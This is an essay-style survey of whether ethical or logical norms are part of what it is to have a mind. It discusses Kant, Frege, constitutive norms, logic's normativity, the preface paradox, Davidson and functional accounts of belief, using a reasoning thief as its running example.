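# Is Ethics Part of What It Is to Have a Mind?

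## What the claim says

Most philosophers of mind ask what minds consist of or what they can do. Another tradition, running from Immanuel Kant in the eighteenth century through the logician Gottlob Frege to living writers such as Robert Brandom, starts from the fact that minds can get things wrong. A believer can make a mistake, and a stone can't, because believing is subject to norms, which are standards for what is correct or for what one ought to do or think. In *Kantian Lessons about Mind, Meaning, and Rationality*, Brandom (2006) credits Kant with the idea that being subject to norms is what separates creatures with minds from things without them. On this view, creatures with minds are different because they are responsible for their judgments and actions, not because they contain some special mental stuff.

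The further claim is that these norms include ethical ones, so that a being with no ethical commitments would not have a mind. This claim has no single author, and related claims vary considerably. Barcsák (2025), in *The Ethics of Logic*, argues that anyone who uses formal logic to gain knowledge about reality takes on commitments to consistency and truth, and calls these commitments ethical. John Corcoran takes a milder position in a 1989 essay whose abstract appears in VIVA Pressbooks' *What is the Role of Logic in Ethics?* He holds that logic and ethics are separate sciences, but that nobody gets far in either without virtues that the other fosters.

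"Ethics" here can mean all norms about how to live and act, or only moral norms, which concern what one owes to others. Much of the claim's appeal comes from arguing for it in the broad sense and then assuming, without further argument, that it holds in the narrow sense.

### Four strengths

It helps to pull four claims apart, from the weakest to the strongest.

1. Assessability: norms of reasoning apply to every thinker, so that others can judge its thinking by them.
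2. Commitment: every thinker is committed to such norms. It holds itself answerable to them, so that its own breach counts for it as a mistake to put right.
3. Moral commitment: some of the commitments that every thinker has are moral.
4. Good conduct: a mind that reasons well will therefore treat others well.

*The Normative Status of Logic*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who believes that Ann is either at the concert or at the museum, and also believes that she is at neither. Something is wrong with these beliefs whether or not the believer cares, and assessability requires nothing more. Commitment also requires the believer to be the sort of creature that would take the clash, if it noticed it, as a reason to change its mind.

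The step from commitment to moral commitment is much bigger, though the word "ethical" can obscure this. A castaway who cared about consistency and truth but about nobody else could honour both of Barcsák's commitments. So a proof that every thinker has these commitments would concern ethics only in the broad sense, and would leave open whether a thinker owes anybody anything.

Having moral commitments does not guarantee good conduct, since people break promises they regard as binding. Getting from "every thinker has moral commitments" to "good reasoners behave well" requires the extra premise that breaking a moral commitment is a failure of reasoning. "Reasons well" must also keep roughly its ordinary meaning. If it is defined to include treating others well, the conclusion is true by definition and uninformative.

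### Chess rules and traffic rules

People who think that norms make something a mind, rather than just applying to minds that already exist, usually draw on a distinction from the philosopher John Searle, with roots in Kant. Regulative norms govern an activity that would exist without them. Traffic rules are regulative, because a driver who ignores every red light is still driving. Constitutive norms create the activity they govern, as the rules of chess do. Someone who moves rooks diagonally and ignores the opponent's objection is no longer playing chess.

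On the constitutive view, norms of reasoning are part of what makes something thinking, just as the rules of chess are part of what makes a game chess. The question about ethics is whether moral norms are also part of what makes something a mind, or whether a mind can flout them and still be a mind, as a driver can break traffic rules and still be driving.

Chess differs from thinking in that anyone can decline to play it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that logic's hold on a thinker does not seem optional in that way. This is a large part of what attracts people to the constitutive view, since nobody could opt out of a morality built into thinking.

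A constitutive norm must still be breakable, though, and Fix explains why in *The Error Condition*. If fruit fell faster than a formulation of the law of gravity allows, the formulation would be false. But if someone drives on the left on an American road, the driver has done something wrong, and the traffic law is not false. So if no thinker could ever reason illogically, the laws of logic would merely describe how thinkers reason, not prescribe how they ought to.

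But constitutive norms seem to rule out error. *Constitutivism without Normative Thresholds* (Lindeman 2017) quotes an example from the philosopher Peter Railton. A chemist who finds that a sample has atomic number 82 concludes that it isn't gold, rather than that it is defective gold. By the same reasoning, if thinking just is obeying the laws of logic, then illogical thinking isn't thinking at all, so there is no bad thinking to criticise.

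Games suggest a way out, because players break constitutive rules all the time. Reiland's *Constitutive Rules* gives several examples. A chess player who castles with two hands breaks a rule and takes the penalty, but the game goes on. A tennis player who steps over the line while serving is still playing tennis. Late in a basketball game, a player may foul an opponent on purpose because it is good strategy, so playing does not even require trying to obey every rule. There are limits (a boxer who starts kicking has stopped boxing), but they leave plenty of room for error.

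Obeying the rules isn't enough to count as playing, either. Someone who knows nothing of chess and happens to push a pawn one square forward has not made a move, and neither has an assistant who shifts pieces on a display board so that spectators can follow a game in another room. Reiland concludes that people play by putting the rules in force for themselves, or accepting them as in force, and then acting under them.

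The same repair works for thinking. A muddled thinker is still a thinker as long as she acknowledges that logic has authority over her thinking. William Taschek, interpreting Frege, suggests that acknowledging this authority means being able to recognise logical mistakes in one's own and other people's reasoning, when one is sincere and reflective and perhaps after some prompting. This is rather vague, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it only as a reasonable place to start. But it does settle why a constitutive norm can be broken, since whether someone counts as a thinker depends on her relation to the norm and not on always obeying it.

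### Assessable, guided, committed

There are at least three such relations, and a thermostat, a crow and a person doing arithmetic illustrate them.

If a thermostat set to 20 degrees leaves the boiler off at 15, we can reasonably call it faulty. But the standard is ours, and the thermostat responds only to temperature, not to the standard for responding to it. *Being subject to the rule to do what the rules tell you* makes the same point about iron, which is sensitive to moisture in the air but not to the rule that iron rusts in moisture. So we can assess the thermostat by a standard it cannot respond to. Some philosophers would not grant it even that much. Vaesen (2006), in *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted*, describes the standard approach as reserving normativity for human agents, and argues against it that normative statements about artefacts are a kind of their own, though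 on either view people do the judging.

In 2002 a captive New Caledonian crow named Betty bent straight garden wire into hooks and used them to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. In a later study she bent straight aluminium strips and partly straightened U-shaped ones. Her actions depended on what a tool must be like to work, and in that sense a norm guided her behaviour.

Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues (2016) report in *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* that 10 of 18 wild-caught crows bent their stick tools in field aviaries, so Betty may have been following a routine natural to her species. This weakens the popular view that she invented the technique. It does much less to weaken the claim that a norm guided her, because guidance doesn't require invention. Guidance does require that behaviour vary with how well the tool suits the task, and Rutz and colleagues think that crows'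 bending does. The distinction between Betty and a thermostat isn't sharp, since a feedback loop is also a sort of guidance. But a simple thermostat cannot change its method when that method fails, whereas Betty developed new methods over many trials.

Finally, a woman adds 36 and 18, writes 44, sees that she forgot to carry the one, and crosses it out. Nobody has penalised her and the error has done no harm. She shows commitment because she treats 44 as her mistake, on the grounds that she was adding and the correct sum is 54. Fix points out that if she had set out to divide, the correct answer would have been 2. Betty needs no such thought, because a strip that fails to lift the bucket is reason enough to bend it again. Commitment doesn't require the woman to be able to state the rule she broke, since plenty of people carry the one without being able to say why it works.

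The philosopher Allan Gibbard drew a similar line between accepting a norm and being in the grip of one. He thought that accepting a norm required language and was unique to humans, but that dogs could also be in the grip of one. Jonathan Birch, in an abstract for Utrecht University's *The Descent of Moral Sentiment* (2016), proposes that being in the grip of a norm comes in several grades, from bare motivational tendencies to quite sophisticated control of action.

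There may also be grades between guidance and full commitment. In *Animal Normativity*, Danón (2019) discusses Hannah Ginsborg's example of a child who has no colour concepts yet but learns from an adult to sort coloured objects into piles. The child senses where each object belongs, and would probably be upset to find one in the wrong pile, but doesn't grasp any general rule. Danón adds the possibility of a creature that can represent how one ought to behave but cannot think about norms as norms. The claim that every thinker is committed to norms is therefore much more demanding if commitment means reflecting on one's principles than if the child already counts as committed.

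### Mind, agent, person

Three more words need fixing, because arguments in this area tend to begin with one of them and finish with another.

A mind, in the widest sense, is anything with mental states, including a creature that can only feel pain. The claim about norms concerns minds that think, meaning minds that use concepts to judge, infer and believe. Philosophers call the capacity to feel "sentience" and the capacity to use concepts and reasons "sapience". An agent is something that acts in pursuit of goals. A person is an agent that we can hold to account and whose choices we ought to respect. An Aeon essay on whether machines could have souls draws these distinctions and notes that many philosophers count most animals, and even some machines, as agents that are not yet persons. A chess program that sacrifices its queen to lure an opponent into checkmate is arguably an agent, but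 nobody holds it to account for the trick.

Brandom, in *PreHegelian Stages in the History of Normativity*, describes selves as normative subjects, beings that can undertake duties and obligations, and explains sapience as the exercise of these normative capacities. If "mind" means a self of this kind, it is unsurprising that minds have something to do with duty. A more informative claim would be that anything able to draw an inference is such a self. Anyone who argues for the first claim and concludes the second has changed the meaning of "mind" partway through, and has excluded animals, infants and perhaps machines without examining any of them.

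### Two claims that sound similar

The claim that ethics is part of having a mind is about the norms minds are themselves committed to. People often take it to mean that minds matter morally, but that is a claim about moral patients, those to whom something is owed. A being can be a moral patient without having any moral commitments. A newborn baby, for example, has a strong claim on our care but no views about its obligations. One can therefore think that every creature that suffers deserves consideration and also that some of these creatures, including some intelligent ones, have no moral commitments at all.

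Others take it as the hopeful idea that intelligence tends to lead to good behaviour. That idea is empirical, so evidence about how intelligent people or other intelligent beings behave would bear on it directly. It is easily confused with the strongest of the four claims, good conduct, which is the claim that treating others well follows from what reasoning is. Even a perfect correlation between intelligence and kindness would not establish that claim, because intelligent people might be kind for some unrelated reason, such as having gone to good schools.

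### The reasoning thief

The claim is hard to test in the abstract, so an example helps. A thief has watched a house for two weeks and infers from the dark windows and uncollected post that the owner is away. Then he sees a neighbour come in to water the plants, realises he was too quick to assume the house would be empty, and changes his plan. He believes what the evidence supports, picks means that will achieve his end, and corrects his reasoning when he finds a conflict in it. He knows the owner will come home frightened and poorer, but he takes this into account only to estimate when she will call the police.

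The thief can be judged by norms of reasoning, and by any ordinary test he is also committed to them, since he treats his hasty inference as a mistake. The dispute is about whether the same is true of ethical norms, and anyone who argues that ethics is part of having a mind has to choose between three views of him.

He might only appear to be thinking well. If so, his reasoning contains a faulty step, and the defender of the claim should be able to point to it.

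The thief might be acting badly without thinking badly, as most people who haven't read any philosophy would probably say. If so, the good conduct claim is false. The moral commitment claim might still be true, but only if the thief can be committed to a norm he gives no sign of acknowledging, which fits poorly with the idea that commitment is acknowledgement.

Alternatively, the thief might not be fully thinking or fully acting. Some constitutivists, who derive the norms that bind every agent from what it is to act, defend this view. Lindeman quotes Christine Korsgaard, who says we can call a badly outdated encyclopedia a poor encyclopedia or deny that it is one. Lindeman is unpersuaded. A colleague once told her that some coffee was so bad it wasn't even coffee, and she maintains that it clearly was. The same difficulty is more serious in the thief's case. The view depends on what "fully"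 means, because if he isn't an agent at all, it is unclear whom we are blaming for the burglary.

The choice affects who counts as a mind, because a strict enough claim will exclude creatures that most of us would have said were thinking. It also affects who can be held responsible. *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) argues that an AI system can be accountable for what it does when its commitments to the relevant norms are strong enough. Finally, the choice determines whether a being could be far cleverer than the thief and have just as little regard for anyone else. If moral commitment is part of thinking, a being without it is as impossible as a chess game without rules, but if it isn't, the thief is already a minor example of such a being.

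## Whether thinking must answer to norms

Philosophers who hold that minds must answer to norms usually begin with logic, because its laws apply whatever anyone is thinking about. Kant told his students that logic concerns how the understanding ought to proceed, not how it does. Frege wrote that the laws of logic prescribe how one should think "if one is to think at all". On that wording, the laws of logic bind everyone who thinks, unlike the rules of chess, which people can avoid by not playing.

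Kant and Frege reach this view by different routes, which Dunn (2024) distinguishes in *Logical Normativity, The Constitutive Laws of Thought, and Our Form of Life*. For Frege, the laws of logic are first of all laws of truth. They describe what follows from what, and they would hold if nobody had ever thought anything. They yield prescriptions only because we ought to judge truly, and Frege admitted that geometry and physics yield prescriptions in the same way. (Metals expand in the heat, so one ought not to judge that they shrink.) Logic differs only in that it covers every subject. Kant, on Dunn's reading, takes the laws of logic to be laws of thought from the start, and explains truth itself by thought's conformity to them. So Frege, unlike Kant, needs an extra norm, that one should judge what is true.

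### Beings who think against logic

In the preface to his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), Frege imagined two sorts of creature whose thinking conflicts with ours. The first sort make judgments that contradict our logical laws, but only because they don't see certain truths at once and have to learn them slowly from experience. The second sort have laws of thought that contradict ours. Such a being might accept that the street gets wet whenever it rains and that it is raining, conclude on principle that the street is dry, and think that we were mistaken. Frege called this "a hitherto unknown kind of madness".

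Frege aimed the example at logicians who took logic to describe how human beings happen to think. They could say only that one set of laws holds for us and another for the aliens. He thought there was also the question of who is right, and that we could not seriously doubt the answer.

It is less clear whether Frege thought the second sort of alien was thinking at all. His phrase "if one is to think at all" suggests that it wasn't, but "madness" suggests that it was, since only a thinker can go mad. John MacFarlane's work on Kant and Frege is compatible with both remarks. On his account, a mental episode counts as thinking only if it is "assessable in light of the laws of logic" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), but it needn't obey them. *The Normativity of Kant's Logical Laws* (Leech 2017) gives the example of a footballer who punches the ball towards the goal and is still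 playing, provided that the punch counts as a foul. On this reading, the alien is thinking, but badly.

Leech's earlier paper, *Logic and the Laws of Thought* (2015), has a good argument for the lenient reading. Suppose someone tells you both that the meeting is on Tuesday and that it isn't. When you point out the contradiction, she sees it and drops one of the claims. Leech asks what her reasoning could have been correcting if a contradictory thought were not a thought at all. The muddle might go away for some other reason, as a headache does, but she could not reject it on logical grounds. Kant also needs contradictions to be thinkable. He argues that an assumption about our knowledge leads to the conclusion that the world is both finite and infinite, and a reader who couldn't entertain that conclusion couldn't follow him in rejecting the assumption.

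But a thinker needs very little to be assessable. Wilfrid Sellars distinguished rules about what to do, which apply only to those who have the concepts to follow them, from rules about how things ought to be. A clock ought to strike on the hour, although it has no concept of an hour. Leech counts the laws of logic as rules of the second kind, because otherwise only people who had taken a logic course could think. She then adds that thinkers should be sensitive to logical correction. Taschek goes further and says that a thinker who recognises her own logical mistake will feel an unconditional obligation to correct it. Such a thinker is committed to logical norms, but the football example doesn't show that thinking requires this commitment, so Taschek's claim needs a separate argument.

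In *Logical Form and the Limits of Thought*, Oza (2020) argues for an intermediate position. People can question almost any of their beliefs, even ones that look true by definition, and still understand what they are talking about. This requires a general ability to notice when one thought supports another or conflicts with it, and Oza holds that this ability consists in following logical rules. If that is right, every thinker follows logical rules, whether or not she regards breaking them as her own mistake.

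### Doing without logic

Another argument that logic is part of thought starts from how hard logic is to doubt. Suppose someone doubts whether "the cat is in and the dog is in" entails "the cat is in". The philosopher Bob Hale argued that accepting such inferences is part of understanding the word "and", so the doubter has only shown that she doesn't understand it.

Vann McGee certainly understands the word "if", yet he rejects modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". His example is the American election of 1980. Polls before the election put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with a second Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. It was reasonable to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan it would be Anderson. By modus ponens, it follows that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson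 would. But anyone who had seen the polls would have said Carter would. All McGee's counterexamples nest one "if" inside another, however, and Hale's claim concerns only simple cases.

Leech thinks the best explanation of why some principles resist rational doubt is that they are constitutive norms of thought. Lekevičius (2026), in *Inferential practices, laws of logic and their normativity*, uses her approach to defend the normativity of logic against recent critics, but agrees with her that Hale's argument cannot establish it. They seem right about Hale, since understanding a word is different from being under an obligation.

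Dunn relies on a related puzzle about whether anyone could adopt a basic rule of logic. In the puzzle, a person who never infers from "all" to "this one" is told that all such inferences are good. To use this advice, she has to infer that a particular inference is good, which is the step she doesn't make. Dunn concludes that a few rules, including this one and modus ponens, must be in place before anyone can reason by a logical theory.

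The puzzle suggests that deductive reasoning cannot start without certain rules, but it doesn't yet show that anyone ought to follow them. Digestion requires enzymes, and it doesn't follow that the stomach ought to use them. Dunn also claims that these rules are norms because of what deductive reasoning is. Even if we accept this, the norms come with deductive reasoning in particular, and a creature that relied on memory and association might never reason deductively.

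### Implication and inference

The best-known attack on all this is Gilbert Harman's *Change in View* (1986). Harman thought that the tradition had confused logic with reasoning. Logic studies implication, which is a relation between propositions, while reasoning is something people do over time when they form beliefs and give them up. Getting from facts about implication to rules for reasoning takes an argument, and Harman doubted that anyone had a good one.

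Sometimes you ought not to believe what your beliefs imply. Suppose you believe that Maria is at home, and that if she is at home then her car is in the drive. You look out of the window and the drive is empty. Your beliefs imply that the car is there, but it would be silly to believe that. The sensible thing is to drop one of the two beliefs, and logic doesn't determine which.

Harman's second complaint was that believing everything that follows from one's beliefs would clutter the mind. Steinberger (2019), in *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, gives the example of a man who believes he is wearing blue socks. It follows that he is wearing blue socks or Elvis Presley was an alien, and further alternatives can be added without end. A man who tried to believe all these consequences would have no time for anything else.

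The rule that we ought to believe whatever our beliefs imply also runs into the principle of explosion, which says that in classical logic a contradiction implies every proposition. Most of us have contradictory beliefs somewhere, perhaps about the date of an appointment. Under the rule, we ought then to believe everything, including that snakes ride bicycles, an example from Hattiangadi's *Is Logic Normative?* (2023). John Broome noticed an even simpler absurdity. Every proposition implies itself, so anyone who happens to believe that the number of stars is even ought to believe it.

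These cases refute the obvious rule, but they don't show that reasoning is free of norms, because they rely on norms themselves. Thinkers ought not to waste their limited time on useless disjunctions, and they ought to respect what they can see rather than believe in the missing car. Harman took a theory of reasoning to be a theory of how people should manage their beliefs. So he opposed the view that logic supplies the norms of thinking, but it is much less clear that he opposed the view that thinking has norms.

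### The author who expects mistakes

MacFarlane responded to Harman by looking for a better rule. He called such rules bridge principles, because they connect a fact about implication with a norm about belief, and he classified them by three features. The norm can be an "ought", a "may" or only a reason. It can require belief in the conclusion or only forbid disbelief. It can govern the conclusion alone, the whole combination of attitudes, or the premises and the conclusion separately, as in "if you ought to believe the premises, you ought to believe the conclusion". These options give eighteen combinations, but only two are needed here.

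- Strong: if some premises imply a conclusion, you ought not to believe all the premises and disbelieve the conclusion.
- Weak: if some premises imply a conclusion, you have a reason not to believe all the premises and disbelieve the conclusion.

Both principles avoid the worst of Harman's cases. Neither requires anyone to form beliefs about Elvis, and you can comply with either by giving up the belief that Maria is at home. Explosion is still awkward. Hattiangadi observes that someone with contradictory beliefs could comply with the strong principle by keeping the contradiction and ceasing to disbelieve its consequences, such as that snakes ride bicycles. She thinks that principles of this sort give a kind of approval to absurd states of mind. This seems too harsh. A drunk who stays at home complies with a rule against driving after drinking, but that doesn't make the rule an endorsement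 of getting drunk. We would need another norm to require the person to drop the contradiction, and neither principle rules that out.

The preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, is a harder test. Hattiangadi gives the example of Sita, who has written a book about birds. Suppose the book contains 300 claims, Sita has checked them so carefully that she is 99 per cent sure of each, and whether one is wrong has no bearing on whether any other is. The chance that all 300 are true is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 0.05, and she should expect around three mistakes. So she writes in the preface that the book no doubt contains errors, and she is right to be about 95 per cent sure of this, even though her 300 claims together imply that it contains none.

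The strong principle implies that Sita ought not to be in this position. To get out of it, she would have to abandon a claim for which she has excellent evidence or persuade herself that she has written a perfect book. Either would make her a worse ornithologist. MacFarlane accepts the principle anyway and concludes that Sita faces a real conflict between norms and so falls short whatever she does.

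The weak principle easily accounts for her case. She has a reason to avoid the combination, but her evidence that authors make mistakes outweighs it. The principle has trouble when there are only a few claims. Suppose her assistant believes just three of them, each with the same 99 per cent confidence, and flatly denies that all three are true. The chance that they are all true is about 0.97. Something is plainly wrong with the assistant's thinking, and saying that he had a reason to do otherwise doesn't capture it.

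Hartry Field found a principle that treats the two of them differently, by using degrees of confidence in place of all-or-nothing belief. Call your doubt about a claim the amount by which your confidence falls short of 1. When some premises imply a conclusion, your doubt about the conclusion should be no greater than your doubts about the premises added together. For n premises this means:

confidence in the conclusion ≥ (sum of confidences in the premises) − (n − 1)

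For the assistant's three claims, the right-hand side is 2.97 − 2, so he should be at least 97 per cent confident that all three are true. For fifty claims the minimum is 50 per cent. For a hundred it is zero, and for Sita's 300 it is 297 − 299, or −2, which is no constraint because confidence can't fall below zero. Unlike the figure of 0.05, Field's formula doesn't depend on the claims being independent, because it allows for the worst case, in which no two errors coincide.

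So one principle explains why disbelieving the conjunction is foolish for three claims and sensible for 300. Hattiangadi offers a counterexample. Suppose Sita writes a mathematics book in which every statement is a theorem. Theorems couldn't have been false, so she ought to be certain of each, and by Field's principle she ought to be certain of all of them together. But she has caught herself making mistakes before and has good reason to think the book contains one.

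Sita probably ought to do these two things in different senses of "ought". A perfect mathematician would be certain of every theorem and have no need to fear mistakes. Sita is not perfect, so she should be a little less than certain of each theorem, and under Field's principle her doubts can then add up as before. The contradiction appears only if we judge her confidence in the theorems by the standard for a perfect mathematician and her modesty by the standard for an imperfect one.

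### Standards, guides and blame

Steinberger thinks the whole debate has suffered from conflating standards of this sort. He distinguishes three functions a norm can have. A directive guides someone deciding what to do or believe. An evaluation sets an ideal by which an outsider can judge the result. An appraisal is the basis for praise and blame.

He explains the difference with a simple utilitarian rule, that one ought to do whatever produces the most happiness. A man lends his bicycle to a friend whose car has broken down, and she dies in an accident on the way to work. By this rule, lending the bicycle was wrong. But the man couldn't have foreseen the crash, so it would be unfair to blame him, and the rule would have been useless to him as advice. The rule may still be the correct standard for evaluating acts.

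Much the same goes for logic. The proof of an arithmetic theorem from axioms you accept may have more steps than there are protons in the visible universe. "Believe what follows from your beliefs" is hopeless advice in such a case, and nobody could blame you for missing the theorem. This isn't a problem if logic only sets an ideal. Steinberger points out that Harman wanted directives, while Field, at least in his later work, offered an evaluation, so both could be right. For directives, Steinberger prefers principles that give reasons. The reasons to respect logic would be nearly decisive when only a few beliefs are involved, and weaker when there are hundreds. He doubts that Field's formula could serve as advice, since people don't know their confidence to two decimal places and can't do the sums in their heads.

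An evaluation requires only that the thinking can be assessed. A directive must be able to guide the thinker, although Steinberger allows that most guidance happens without conscious thought. An appraisal applies only if she could have known better. None of these conditions amounts to commitment to the norm, since a teacher can fairly mark down a student who sees the error clearly and doesn't care.

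The preface paradox is also a problem for Taschek's claim that a thinker who sees her own logical mistake will feel an unconditional obligation to correct it. Sita sees that her beliefs can't all be true, but she doesn't revise them. Her inconsistency may not be a mistake, in which case thinking well doesn't always require consistency. Or it may be a mistake she can reasonably live with, in which case the obligation is conditional. Either way, the logical norm that every thinker must acknowledge is looser than "never contradict yourself".

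### Where logic's norms come from

Gillian Russell takes the doubts further in *Logic isn't Normative* (2020). She distinguishes three ways in which a theory can be mixed up with norms, and argues that logic is mixed up with them only in the weakest way, which does not require logic itself to be normative. Logic describes which conclusions follow from which premises. As Hattiangadi explains, if we add that people ought to have only true beliefs, or ought to avoid reasoning to false conclusions, we get advice about what to believe, but the "ought" comes from the premise we added. Similarly, the breaking strain of a rope has consequences for climbers, but that doesn't make materials science a branch of ethics. Massolo (2023) describes Russell as accusing the other side of the naturalistic fallacy, the error of drawing an "ought" from a plain statement of fact.

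Hattiangadi tests the stronger claim that norms are part of the meaning of statements about what implies what. If they were, anyone who understood the word "valid" would have to accept some bridge principle. But for each principle she examines, she finds that someone who understands validity could sensibly reject it. Her main example is Harman, who accepts that "blue socks" implies "blue socks or Elvis" but denies that anyone ought to believe the second because they believe the first, and it would be odd to say that he didn't understand validity.

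Russell and Hattiangadi may well be right that logic has no norms of its own, but thinking might still have some. Russell's extra premise, that one ought to believe only what is true, is a norm about belief. If it holds just because of what belief is, every believer is subject to it, and the constitutive view survives in a slightly different form. Leech points out that if the fundamental norm of thought were to aim at happiness, even through self-delusion, the laws of logic would stay the same but would no longer matter to how we ought to think.

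Niko Kolodny denies that there is any requirement to be consistent for its own sake. When someone believes both that the shop is open and that it isn't, he thinks her mistake is that she holds at least one belief the evidence doesn't support. If the evidence supports the belief that the shop is open, believing only that it is shut would make her consistent but wouldn't improve matters. Broome replies that this assumes the evidence always favours one side. Either way, Kolodny still holds believers to a norm, though it is one of evidence rather than logic.

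### What an interpreter has to assume

The American philosopher Donald Davidson approached belief by asking how we find out what anyone believes. If we meet a man whose language we don't know, we can observe which sentences he accepts and in what circumstances. But we can't work out what his sentences mean without knowing what he believes, or what he believes without knowing what his sentences mean. Davidson's solution was to assume that the man is mostly consistent and mostly right about his surroundings, because otherwise his sentences could mean anything.

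We also interpret speakers of our own language this way. In a 1974 essay, Davidson imagined a friend who watches a ketch sail past and calls it a handsome yawl. Both are two-masted boats, but they differ in where the smaller mast stands. Your friend might have mistaken the ketch for a yawl. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, though, he more likely uses the word "yawl" differently from you. Each interpretation credits him with a sensible pattern of beliefs, and we choose the one that makes better sense of him.

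Davidson drew a conclusion about belief itself. A belief is a belief about boats only because of its connections with other beliefs, for instance that boats float and that people sail in them. Someone whose supposed beliefs about boats connected with nothing, or contradicted one another at every turn, would have no beliefs about boats. So anything that has beliefs must be largely rational. He allowed for plenty of error, but thought that error makes sense only against a background of getting things right. (He also concluded that creatures without language have no beliefs, which few people with a dog accept.)

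A natural objection is that this argument is only about interpreters, and that an irrational creature might have beliefs even if we can't discover them. Davidson would answer that there is nothing to a belief beyond what a fully informed interpreter could find out. Many philosophers reject that answer because they think beliefs are brain states that exist whether or not anyone could decipher them.

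Davidson's argument has another gap even if we grant him this. Saying that a believer's thoughts fall into a largely rational pattern describes them without establishing that they ought to fall into it. Timothy Schroeder argued in 2003 that Davidson's theory of mind is not normative for roughly this reason. A norm sorts things into those that conform and those that don't, and it also has some force, so that things ought to conform. Davidson uses the norms of rationality for sorting, and his argument would work even if they had no force. On that reading, he shows that every believer can be assessed against these norms and conforms to them quite well.

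In an early paper, Davidson explained actions by pairs of attitudes. A man flips a switch, for example, because he wants the light on and believes that flipping the switch will turn it on. Nick Zangwill, as Kaneko (2011) reports in *The Normativity of the Mental*, holds that such attitudes have norms as part of their essence. Someone with this desire and this belief should want to flip the switch. Zangwill calls norms that connect one attitude with another horizontal. Vertical norms connect attitudes with the world, requiring that beliefs be true and desires be satisfied. He thinks we need the horizontal norms to tell a belief from a desire, because the vertical norms for both require only a fit with the world.

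### From "correct" to "ought"

Ralph Wedgwood and Paul Boghossian rely on the vertical norm for belief. We can suppose or imagine something false without making a mistake, but a false belief is incorrect however useful or comforting it may be. Wedgwood takes this to be part of what makes it a belief. According to the argument, one ought not to have incorrect beliefs, so one ought to believe only truths, and since this follows from what belief is, it applies to every believer. Boghossian extends the argument to content. He suggests that we understand what it is for a thought to have a content by understanding what it would be to believe that content.

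Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss object to inferring "ought not" from "incorrect". Calling a belief correct may simply classify it as true. Hattiangadi has pressed the same objection. A child can fail to meet the height requirement for a fairground ride, but it doesn't follow that the child ought to be taller. We do criticise people for false beliefs, but often because of what the beliefs lead to. A false belief about the strength of a bridge can kill people, but one about the number of daisies in a field seems to breach no duty.

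Defenders can say that belief differs from height. A child who learns that she is too short stays the same height, but someone who learns that her belief is false normally stops believing it. This shows that regard for truth guides belief, but it shows commitment only if the believer thinks she got something wrong, as the woman who wrote 44 for 36 plus 18 did. She might instead give up the belief automatically, as in a reflex.

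Glüer and Wikforss also argue that the truth norm can't guide anyone. To follow the rule "believe that it is raining only if it is raining", you first have to find out whether it is raining. By then you already have a belief about it, so the rule can't guide you in forming one. This is a strong objection if the norm has to be a directive. In Steinberger's terms, though, it could be an evaluation, and the guidance could come from rules about evidence that you can follow, such as "look out of the window first".

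Krister Bykvist and Hattiangadi showed in 2007 that it is hard even to state the norm. One version says that for any proposition, you ought to believe it if and only if it is true. That would require us to believe every truth, including how many daisies are in every field. The norm still fails if it is limited to propositions we have considered. The sentence "it is raining and nobody believes that it is raining" could easily be true, say on a wet night when everyone is asleep. But nobody can believe it and be right, because as soon as someone believes it, somebody believes that it is raining, and the sentence is false. So the norm requires us to believe some truths that would become false if we believed them.

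On a weaker version, you ought to believe something only if it is true. This avoids the problem, but it doesn't forbid false beliefs. If a proposition is false, it follows that you have no duty to believe it, but not that you have a duty not to believe it. Similarly, "you ought to attend only if invited" doesn't bar an uninvited guest whom the host is happy to see.

The best version simply prohibits believing what is false, and Daniel Whiting has defended a norm of this kind. Believing the sentence about the rain would always violate it, and not believing that sentence never would. But we could also comply by believing nothing, so the prohibition can't be all that makes someone a good thinker. It seems defensible as a standard that applies to every belief just because it is a belief. The argument that it brings an obligation with it still faces Glüer and Wikforss's first objection, which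 the technical repairs don't answer.

### Standards without obligations

Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske argue that there can be a standard of correctness without anyone being committed to anything. A heart's function is to pump blood because past hearts, by pumping blood, led to more hearts. A heart that can't pump is defective whatever we think of it, which may not be true of a thermostat, and the heart doesn't hold itself to any standard. In a 1984 book, Millikan proposed that beliefs and other representations get their standards in a similar way, from what the mechanisms that produce and use them were selected to do.

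Dretske discussed certain marine bacteria with tiny magnets inside them. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets pull them downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. If someone holds a bar magnet over them, they swim up and die. The bacteria may have misrepresented where the safe water is. If so, they are in error by some standard, even though no bacterium regards anything as its mistake. Dretske later argued that beliefs, too, can owe their content to their history without this creating any obligation.

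These accounts have problems too. Dretske saw that we could equally say that the magnets represent the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case the bacteria were right but unlucky. Their history may not settle which description is correct, and human beliefs are far more specific than anything a bacterium has. Selection can also favour useful false beliefs. If slightly inflated confidence helped our ancestors to find mates, a man who overrates his own charm may be working just as selection shaped him to, even though his belief is false. A belief can therefore meet the biological standard without being true, and a defender of functions has to explain why truth is the standard for belief.

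If Millikan and Dretske can meet these difficulties, a creature could have beliefs, including false ones, without being committed to any norm. Those who hold that every thinker is committed to norms would then have to explain what commitment adds. Perhaps only believers who can ask whether a belief is justified, as well as respond when it fails, are committed. Defenders would then have to give up the claim about every thinker, unless they reserve "thinking" for what these believers do.

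### What the thief answers to

The thief from earlier, waiting outside the dark house, needs the owner to be away, the alarm off, the neighbour asleep and the back window unlocked. If he is 90 per cent sure of each, then by Field's principle he should be at least 60 per cent sure that everything will go right, and about 66 per cent sure if the four things are independent. If he is only 20 per cent sure, his reasoning has gone wrong, and anyone can say so by the standards of logic and probability. MacFarlane's condition, which makes the thief assessable, requires nothing beyond those standards.

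Davidson's argument also applies to the burglar. We can tell that he is planning a burglary only because his beliefs, wants and movements make sense together. If he studied the house for two weeks, decided that it was empty, and then left town without trying to break in, we would start to wonder what he had been thinking about. So by being good at burglary, he is assessable on Davidson's argument and, if Oza's argument succeeds, guided by logical rules.

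He probably does better than his victim at believing what is true. He is right that her window is unlocked, while she wrongly believes that her house is secure. By Wedgwood's standard, only her belief is at fault. A biological standard would give much the same result, since his eyes and memory are doing what they are for.

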